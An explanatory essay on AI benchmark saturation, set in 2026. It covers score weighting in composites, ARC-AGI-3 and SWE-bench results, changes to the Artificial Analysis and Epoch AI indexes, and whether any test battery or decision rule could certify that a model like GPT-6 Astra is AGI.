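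### How a test loses its weight

Suppose an evaluator averages three tests with equal weights, and a model's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on another. Test C is saturated, and nearly every model scores within a point or two of 98%. Each test's share of the differences in the composite then depends on its variance, which is the standard deviation squared:

| Test | Published weight | Standard deviation across models | Variance | Share of differences in the composite |
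|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 15 | 225 | 69% |
| B | 33% | 10 | 100 | 31% |
| C | 33% | 1 | 1 | 0.3% |

Readers can use the published weights to calculate the composite score, but not to determine why one model scores higher than another. A model could come last on test C with almost no effect on its composite score relative to other models.

Real AI tests correlate, but this raises test C's share only slightly. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.7, close to the average that Ilić and Gignac found, the shares would be about 60%, 37% and 3%. The evaluator could give the tests equal influence by dividing each score by its test's standard deviation. But one point on test C would then count as much as 15 points on test A, and one point on a saturated test may depend on a few ambiguous questions.

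The AGI score gives every ability a weight of 10%, but the abilities contributed unequally to the 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On-the-spot reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing accounted for 19 of the 30 points, while long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval and speed added none. If every later model gets full marks in mathematics, as GPT-5 did, mathematics won't affect their ranking either.

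ARC Prize's *Results* show saturation on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the organisation's three benchmarks. Ten entries from June to November 2026 all score 98.5% on it, but they range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. An average of the two benchmarks would therefore rank these ten entirely by their ARC-AGI-2 scores.

The real maximum can also be well below 100%. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. If the answer key is wrong for those problems, a perfect mathematician would score 57%, and a model at 50% would be close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the organisation rescales such scores so that the highest achievable score becomes 100%. Krakauer estimated maximum scores from how the best scores levelled off over time, and got 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA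 Diamond. The method is rough, since it also gave an impossible 104% for a coding test.

### Ranking systems and meeting a standard

When several models reach the maximum score on a test, the test can no longer rank them, though they may still differ in ability. If the purpose is to judge systems against a standard, reaching the maximum is the desired result. For example, it is good news if everyone in a class passes a driving test, as long as the test covers what a driver needs to be able to do.

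Hendrycks and colleagues make this condition explicit by distinguishing between solving a dataset and solving a task, which is the whole range of problems that the dataset's questions are meant to represent. A system might answer every question in an arithmetic dataset and still go wrong when a new problem mentions an irrelevant number. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore usually treat a high score on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for solving the task. They add that a system could solve all the examples in their own paper without having solved the tasks.

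Because graders choose their own tests for the AGI score, they can replace a saturated dataset with a better one, meaning one that covers more of the task at the same difficulty. A harder test changes the standard. If a grader replaced the mathematics questions with FrontierMath problems, GPT-5 could lose many of its 10 points, but nearly every well-educated adult would do badly too.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

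ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar computer games, went from almost unsolved to saturated within months. The table gives the harness where ARC Prize has identified it, because Astra's results show how much the harness matters:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Standard |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
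| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not labelled |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not labelled |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not labelled |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not labelled |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not labelled |

The spring scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The unlabelled scores come from the organisation's results list, which has a single column for the benchmark. That column appears to mix harnesses, since its GPT-5.6 entry matches the Standard result and its GPT-6 entry matches the Provider Adapter result. The change of harness can't explain all of the progress, because the best OpenAI score with the Standard harness alone rose from 0.43% to 62.7% between spring and September.

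Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which models an evaluator wants to compare. This one still separates weaker models from the leaders. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, so the benchmark could still help someone choose between a small model and a large one.

Scores near zero hide differences just as scores near 100% do. ARC Prize studied 160 replays and reasoning records from the two spring models and found that they failed in different ways. Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%, tended to settle on a wrong theory of a game and act on it. GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, was more likely to come up with the right idea, but it kept considering others and didn't turn the right one into a plan.

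The replays also contain a small example of solving an item without solving the task. Opus 4.7 misunderstood what a click did in one game but still finished the first level in 37 actions, because the mistake didn't matter there. The second level required the real rule, and the model kept its wrong theory and never recovered.

A model that often made this kind of mistake could not have scored 97% by November, because later levels build on earlier ones and count for more. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt says that Astra had effectively reached human level on the benchmark. That claim is well supported for these games. ARC Prize also compares the games to the unfamiliar websites and office tools that an AI agent would meet at work. Evaluators would need to test the same models on new websites and tools to support a claim about those, because a score on the 55 private games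 can't rise past 100% to provide the evidence.

### When the scores stop meaning what they did

SWE-bench Verified shows that a test can become useless before models have mastered the task. It consists of 500 bug reports and feature requests from real open-source projects, which human reviewers screened for quality. A model edits the project's code, and software tests check the result. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the software tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

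The two faults make each other worse. Suppose 50 of the 500 problems had faulty tests, such as one that required a function name the request never mentioned. A model that fixed every bug properly, without having seen the original solutions, would score 90%. A model that scored 95% must have passed at least 25 of the faulty tests, most likely because it remembered details such as function names from the original code. Above 90%, models would rank higher for remembering the answers, and better programming would not raise their scores.

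Rescaling the scores can correct for faulty items, but it can't remove the effect of training exposure.

### Replacing the tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a composite called the Intelligence Index and replaces its parts as they wear out. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records the changes:

| Date | Removed or replaced | Added |
|---|---|---|
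| August 2025 | MATH-500 and AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | AIME 2025, IFBench (following instructions) |
| January 2026 | AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro (knowledge), LiveCodeBench (programming) | GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt (research physics) |
| June 2026 | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard (computer tasks), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
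| September 2026 | GPQA Diamond (science questions), Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | AA-Briefcase (long office projects), GDP.pdf (long documents), Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA (business software) |
| October 2026 | GDPval-AA, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR (long documents), Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, a harder CritPt |

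In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. In September, Artificial Analysis retired GPQA Diamond for the same reason. It also raised the share of the index that depends on private questions or answers from 20% to 40%, to make it harder for developers to prepare for the tests. None of the nine tests in the June version appeared in the same form in the November version.

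Replacement restores the influence that a saturated test has lost. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40%, so the test clearly affects their ranking. The cost is that scores from different versions aren't comparable:

| Model | July or August 2026 | September 2026, after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 |
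| GPT-6 Astra | Not yet released | 53 |

Both sets of figures are from Artificial Analysis. The earlier ones date from July 2026 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and from August for Opus 5, and the later ones date from September. Someone who compared Astra's 53 with its predecessor's earlier 59 would conclude that OpenAI's models had become worse, but on the September version Astra leads its predecessor by 6 points. Adding a fixed number of points to the new scores wouldn't make them comparable with the old ones, because Fable 5 lost 10 points while the other two lost 12.

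Artificial Analysis recalculates scores for existing models when it changes the index, so comparisons within one version are fair. That suits its stated purpose of helping people compare language models.

The changes make the index less suitable for judging models against a fixed standard. For the new version of CritPt, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solved those 30 and half of the rest would score 71% on the full set but only 50% on the hard subset. The subset is better for ranking because solving four more problems adds 10 points instead of about 6. But a 50% score on problems chosen because models failed them doesn't mean the model can do half of research physics.

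Artificial Analysis has also dropped a comparison with human experts from the index. In the June version, a score of 1,000 on GDPval-AA represented human expert performance. In September, Artificial Analysis tied the scale to an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and in October it removed the test from the index. AA-Briefcase, which replaced GDPval-AA as the main test of office work, rates models against one another, with GPT-5.5 fixed at 1,000. Artificial Analysis says it may adjust how these ratings convert into index points as models improve, so that the index continues to distinguish between them.

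### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Epoch AI has a different solution. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) keeps the old tests and uses them to connect models from different years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which resembles the way exam boards compare students who took different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

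C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from a large table of results, without using a model's size or release date.

The following invented example has two tests, each with a slope of 0.1. The old test's difficulty is set at 100 as the scale's reference point.

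| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (oldest) | 50% | Not taken | 100 |
| Q | 90% | 27% | 122 |
| R (newest) | Not taken | 73% | 142 |

P scored 50% on the old test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, which is 100. Q scored 90% on the old test, which puts its capability 22 points higher, at 122. Q scored 27% on the new test, which puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty, so the new test's difficulty is 132. R scored 73% on the new test, which puts its capability 10 points above that difficulty, at 142. P and R can be compared even though they never took the same test, because Q took both.

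Epoch AI's *Overview* calls this process stitching tests together. In practice, many models connect each pair of tests, and the estimates have margins of error. By September 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum.

The formula also shows why a saturated test gives so little information about a strong model. With a slope of 0.1, one extra point of capability raises a score of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points, but a score of 99% by only 0.1. Small errors in a score near the ceiling therefore cause large errors in estimated capability. If Q had scored 95% on the old test instead of 90%, its estimated capability would be about 7 points higher, and so would R's. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

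Tests reach their ceilings at different speeds. Two of the benchmarks in the index, ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, have the same estimated difficulty, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI-1 and about 35 on WeirdML. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off behind such differences. A test whose questions are all about equally hard separates similar models well but soon saturates. A test that mixes easy and hard questions is useful for longer, but its results are noisier because it has fewer questions at each level of difficulty.

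The method still needs a supply of unsaturated tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Both tests are in Epoch AI's index. If a future model scored above 90% on all but three of the tests it took, Epoch AI's rule would exclude the model until someone produced harder tests.

### Whether the scale still measures the same abilities

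The example with P, Q and R assumes that both tests measure the same capability. Suppose instead that the new test measured coding and Q's developers had trained it heavily on code. Q might then score 50% on the new test instead of 27%. The new test's estimated difficulty would drop to 122, and R's estimated capability would fall from 142 to 132 although nothing about R had changed.

When benchmarks have many models in common, one specialised model has less effect on the results, but this doesn't help if nearly all developers specialise in the same direction. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which can reveal some of these differences.

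The index can measure different abilities in old and new models even if old tests stay in the calculation. A 2023 model's position depends mainly on tests of common sense and general knowledge, such as HellaSwag and MMLU. A leading model of late 2026 would be near the ceiling on those, so its position would depend on harder tests of mathematics, programming and computer use. In Krakauer's data, developers and testers had stopped reporting HellaSwag scores for later models. If a new model were worse at common sense but better at programming, the index might show only the improvement.

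Placing people on the same scale is harder still, because different tests are often hard for people and for models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. This allows it to include human results, but it produces a profile rather than a single number.

### What the current indexes leave out

The table groups the current components of both indexes by their nearest equivalents in the AGI score. It lists all the tests in the Intelligence Index but only examples from the 59 in Epoch AI's index. Many tests require several abilities, so some appear twice and others could reasonably go elsewhere.

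| Ability | Intelligence Index, November 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | AA-Omniscience, half of HLE-Diamond | MMLU, TriviaQA, HellaSwag |
| Reading and writing | GDP.pdf, AA-Briefcase | Fiction.liveBench, Lech Mazur Writing |
| Mathematics | Parts of HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science | FrontierMath, GSM8K, ProofBench |
| On-the-spot reasoning | CritPt and half of HLE-Diamond, both mixed with expert knowledge | ARC-AGI-1 and 2, Chess Puzzles |
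| Working memory | Text only, through long documents | Mostly text, through long stories |
| Long-term memory storage | None | None |
| Long-term memory retrieval | AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate | SimpleQA Verified |
| Visual processing | Some questions in HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf | VPCT, GeoBench, OSWorld |
| Auditory processing | None | None |
| Speed | None (published separately) | None |
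| No equivalent: programming and computer work | FrontierCode, both Terminal-Bench tests, AutomationBench-AA | SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0, The Agent Company |

Neither index tests hearing or memory of earlier sessions. Neither has a component devoted to understanding other people, although a few of the older tests in Epoch AI's index include social questions. Tasks that a model carries out with software tools make up 60% of the Intelligence Index's weight, up from 50% in June. Artificial Analysis tests visual reasoning and speech separately, so their absence from the index is partly deliberate.

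A test is useful in a ranking only if it is hard enough to separate the leading models and cheap enough to mark for every new release. Software or AI models mark all the answers in the Intelligence Index. Epoch AI chooses tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, but it excludes those whose results don't fit a scale from 0 to 1, such as ratings based on people's votes between two websites.

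However, ease of marking doesn't explain every change. Artificial Analysis has replaced multiple-choice questions, the easiest kind to mark, with office projects that need a panel of three AI judges. Its index has moved towards paid work on a computer at least as much as towards tasks that are easy to mark.

AA-Briefcase shows how such a test can leave out memory even when the job requires it. Each scenario is a business project lasting several weeks, with two to five tasks a week. A person doing this work would remember earlier decisions and build on their own reports. Artificial Analysis runs each task separately, without the model's earlier work, and may supply standard versions of the earlier documents for later tasks. This keeps an early mistake from affecting later results, but it also means a model with no long-term memory storage could get full marks for the whole project.

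Outside the index, Artificial Analysis has begun to test something closer to learning. In a research preview from November 2026, a model controls a simulated robot and gets five practice attempts at each task. It then faces ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. Adding such a test to the index would reward models that learn from practice, though only within one short exercise.

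Evaluators could also avoid ceilings without changing what the score measures to fit the hardest available tests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 sets of criteria to rate how much of each ability a question demands. The ratings describe the questions, so they don't change when models improve. The study used them to build ability profiles for 15 language models and predict their results on new questions. Evaluators can use such ratings to add harder questions to a reasoning scale without making it measure programming instead. But someone still has to write questions for every ability, and questions that a model answers in a single session can't measure long-term memory storage, however they are rated.

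## Whether a score can certify general intelligence

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the press briefing that people might later regard it as the first AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. According to Fortune (2026), he also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he once expected.

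Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He had a stake in the answer, because Nvidia's chips trained Astra and the company had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Huang did not define AGI this time. In March he had said much the same on Lex Fridman's podcast, where Fridman's test was whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that few AI researchers accept that test.

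The strongest evidence that Astra had general intelligence was its score of 99.9% on the unfamiliar computer games of ARC-AGI-3. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, declined to call the model AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. ARC Prize had warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

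A week after the release, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, assessed Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain.

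The Society also warns against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only formalised and checked it.

### From a high score to general intelligence

Nobody has published an AGI score for Astra. Suppose that someone did, and that it was 95%. To conclude that Astra had general intelligence, a reader would have to accept four premises:

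1. The battery covers every ability that general intelligence requires.
2. Its items measure the same abilities in machines as in people.
3. The rule for combining the results exposes any missing ability.
4. The pass mark is set at the level where general intelligence begins.

If a test battery omits an ability, a system can get full marks and still fail at tasks that need it, as the patient EVR did after damage to his frontal lobes.

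A system can pass an invalid test item without using the ability it is meant to test, as when a model copies digits from its prompt in a memory test. A system can also fail an invalid item despite having the ability, as when a model misreads the picture in a test of spatial memory.

A scoring rule that hides gaps in ability is the easiest of the four problems to fix, because an evaluator can report the lowest ability score beside the total.

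The pass mark has had the least study. Nobody has shown that systems scoring 100% on the AGI score can do something important that systems scoring 95% can't. A licensing authority can check its driving test by comparing the accident records of people who barely passed with those of people who did better. Evaluators of AI would need a similar record of how systems with different scores performed after testing, but they have scores for only two models.

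Doubts about the premises add up. An evaluator who is 80% confident in each of the four premises, and thinks they are independent, can be only about 41% confident that all four are true. The system might still have general intelligence, but the score wouldn't have established that it does.

Refuting a claim of general intelligence with a low score takes less support than establishing it with a high one. If storing new memories is essential to an educated adult's versatility, and the test of it is valid, then a zero on that test refutes the claim, regardless of what else the battery leaves out or how the evaluator averages the results.

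### Three decision rules

The simplest rule is to require 100% on the AGI score. This excludes any system without long-term memory storage, but also any system that can't keep time to music.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would instead place a system within the range of human performance on each of their ten faculties. The comparison group would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would take the same tasks under the same conditions. A system below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness, and one above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues chose the 99th percentile over the best score because the margin of error on a maximum is hard to estimate. Even if a system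 reached the 99th percentile in all ten, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

Most people would fail a standard of "above the median in all ten," though it sounds like a description of an average person. If the ten scores were unrelated, about one person in 1,000 would meet it. If the scores followed a bell curve and each pair correlated at 0.5, roughly the usual figure for human mental tests, one in 11 would. Under the same assumptions, about one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile in all ten.

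A system that forgot everything between sessions might still pass. Burnell and colleagues say that AI systems should be able to learn and retain new knowledge over time, but they give each faculty one overall score and don't specify how to calculate it. Their memory faculty includes both general knowledge and memory for events. If the two had equal weight, a system that was 3 standard deviations above the human average in knowledge and 2.5 below it in memory for events would have a memory score above the median. The tests of learning could also fail to detect the gap if each of them fitted into a single session.

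The third rule comes from a bet. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, say that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. They divide the tasks by the level of human ability required:

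| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; follow a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

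Under the terms of Marcus and Brundage's bet, ten separate systems wouldn't count, though developers may tailor one system to a task within reason, using about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. A panel of judges has wide discretion over the result. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

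Any eight of these tasks must include at least two from the bottom row, so hardly any well-educated adult could pass. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the list as a concrete version of the well-educated-adult standard, but the list is older than that standard and much harder to meet. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. Forrester also notes that Marcus, who accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions", had helped develop the definition behind the AGI score and then turned to the ten tasks. The superintelligence objection is fair if failing the list is supposed to show that a system lacks general intelligence, but Marcus and Brundage claim only that passing would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

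*On Progress Toward AGI* quotes a post from Astra's launch in which Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. A few days later, Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof. This is directly relevant to the last task, although the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

None of the ten tasks requires a system to recall anything from an earlier session. Writing a book or making a major discovery might take months, but a system could fail both and still pass the other eight.

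| Rule | Could a system without long-term memory storage pass? |
|---|---|
| 100% on the AGI score | No, its maximum is 90% |
| Above the human median in all ten faculties | Yes, if strengths within a faculty can offset the gap |
| 99th percentile in all ten faculties | Only with extreme strengths elsewhere in the same faculty |
| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Yes |

Brockman would probably reject the question. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he says that whether a system keeps its memories in its parameters or in a scratchpad is a detail, and that written notes have worked surprisingly well. He cares about whether the system can learn from a user and adapt. That position is reasonable, but it makes the claim about Astra depend on how well its notes work over months, and ARC-AGI-3 tests memory only within a single game.

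### The chance of passing every test

A conjunctive rule, which requires a pass in every ability, exposes gaps. But it also fails some systems that have no gaps, because every test sometimes gives the wrong result.

Suppose a system has all ten abilities and passes each test with probability 0.95. If the results are independent, the chance of passing all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so four qualified systems in ten would fail. To pass 95% of qualified systems, each test would have to pass them about 99.5% of the time.

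A system that deserves full marks is even less likely to get them on the AGI score, because it has more than 50 separately scored parts. If the system had a 95% chance of full marks on each part, it would get full marks overall less than 8% of the time.

The obvious remedy is to allow one or two failures, but this also lets systems with a real gap pass. The next table adds a second system that entirely lacks one ability, with a 5% chance of passing the test for it by luck, and is as good as the first system on the other nine tests.

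| Rule | Qualified system passes | System lacking one ability passes |
|---|---|---|
| All ten tests, one attempt each | 60% | 3% |
| At least nine of ten | 91% | 65% |
| At least eight of ten | 99% | 93% |
| All ten, by majority of three attempts | 93% | 0.7% |
| All ten, by best of three attempts | 99.9% | 14% |

An eight-of-ten rule hardly distinguishes the two systems. Repeating every test three times and taking the majority result distinguishes them much better because it reduces both kinds of error. Letting a system retake only the tests it failed (the "best of three" row) helps qualified systems pass, but the system with a missing ability then passes more than four times as often as it did with one attempt. A company that reruns a benchmark until its model passes is using this rule, whether or not it discloses this.

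These figures assume independent errors. If one fault, such as a harness that drops messages, caused all of a qualified system's failures at once, the system would pass all ten tests up to 95% of the time. Repeating the tests helps less when the errors are in the questions. If the answer key is wrong, a good system will fail on every attempt, and only new items will reveal the mistake.

Margins of error can also show which abilities need more testing. The AGI score's pass mark for deduction is 86%. A system that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly has a margin of about 6 points either way, so its true accuracy could be 84%, which is below the pass mark. If it answers 900 of 1,000 correctly, the margin falls to about 2 points and the system is clearly above the pass mark. An evaluator could label an ability "undecided" whenever the pass mark falls within the margin of error, and then spend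 the testing budget on the undecided abilities.

Burnell and colleagues list three kinds of uncertainty: the randomness of a system's answers, the quality and variety of the tasks, and whether the tasks isolate the intended faculty. Even a narrow margin of error covers only the first, which is also the only one that more attempts reduce.

### Rival ideas of general intelligence

Some people reject the whole approach because they don't think general intelligence requires every human ability. A blind person would lose points for visual processing, and the amnesia patient H.M. would have lost them for long-term memory storage, but few people would say that either lacked general intelligence. H.M. is the closer comparison to a language model, since both built up their knowledge before they lost the ability to add to it.

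Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers generality and level of intelligence to be separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Brain damage can destroy a person's language and spare their mathematics, but these models don't separate the two cleanly, so a model that learns to predict text acquires an open-ended range of other abilities. On this view, AGI arrived years ago, and a composite score measures only how good it has become.

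Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse benchmark performance with real-world flexibility. Agüera y Arcas can accept that today's models are inflexible and still call them general, but the word then loses much of its practical meaning, since a "general" system might, like H.M., be unable to do most jobs.

François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The argument for this view is that developers can prepare a system for any fixed list of tasks, given enough data and effort. Success on the list may then reflect the preparation, whereas a task that nobody prepared for shows what the system can do by itself.

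Astra did well by this standard, usually needing fewer moves than people to learn a game. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to go on needing far more. But learning also takes data and energy. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to consume the whole internet first. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a human player's brain activity is worth less than a tenth of a cent per game, while Astra's best run cost about $340 a game. The $340 covers much more than electricity, but the gap is enormous. Astra therefore learns more efficiently than people or far less efficiently, depending on which resource is measured.

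The efficiency view also needs to require some memory. Someone who learned to drive in one lesson but forgot how by the next morning wouldn't have acquired the skill, however few mistakes they made in the lesson.

The remaining alternative is to judge systems by their work. OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that could outperform people at most economically valuable work. A real job requires many abilities at once, including any that psychologists never listed, and an employer soon notices if a worker forgets every instruction overnight. Judging systems this way also doesn't require anyone to choose weights or prove that a test item measures working memory.

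By this test, the evidence on Astra is mixed. OpenAI reports that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests tasks in business software, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is rapid progress, but Astra still failed most of the benchmark. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI. GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, had moved his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify at his request, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

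Halperin would look for signs of AGI in real interest rates (rates after inflation). His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real rates, so if investors expected AI to bring 10% growth, real rates would be near 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, and Astra's release barely moved them. But real rates reflect what investors expect, and investors may misjudge a model's abilities or correctly expect companies to be slow to use them.

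Work has other drawbacks as a standard. A system's output at work depends on its price, its tools and its colleagues' help as well as its intelligence. Huang's criterion of a billion-dollar company is an extreme case, since a single lucky product could satisfy it. Results at work also come too late for an evaluator who wants to know before deployment whether a system can run a lawsuit. That evaluator has to use some kind of test, and a good test battery can help explain why the system fails.

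Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under Chollet's definition and the CHC-based one, and it could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 strengthen the case for AGI under Chollet's definition. The result under the CHC-based definition can't change until someone runs its test battery on a newer model.

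### The panel that was to verify AGI

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and a clause in their agreement made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had, according to Fortune (2025). Willison, a programmer who has followed the clause's history, quotes a report that an earlier version tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits.

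The two companies changed this in an agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

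Independent verification was better than letting OpenAI judge its own claim, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early. But the announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel, what definition they would apply or what evidence they would require. Experts who shared Agüera y Arcas's view could have verified AGI at once, while experts who insisted on long-term memory storage in the model itself could have refused for years.

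In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. They amended the agreement again two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September, the payments no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached.
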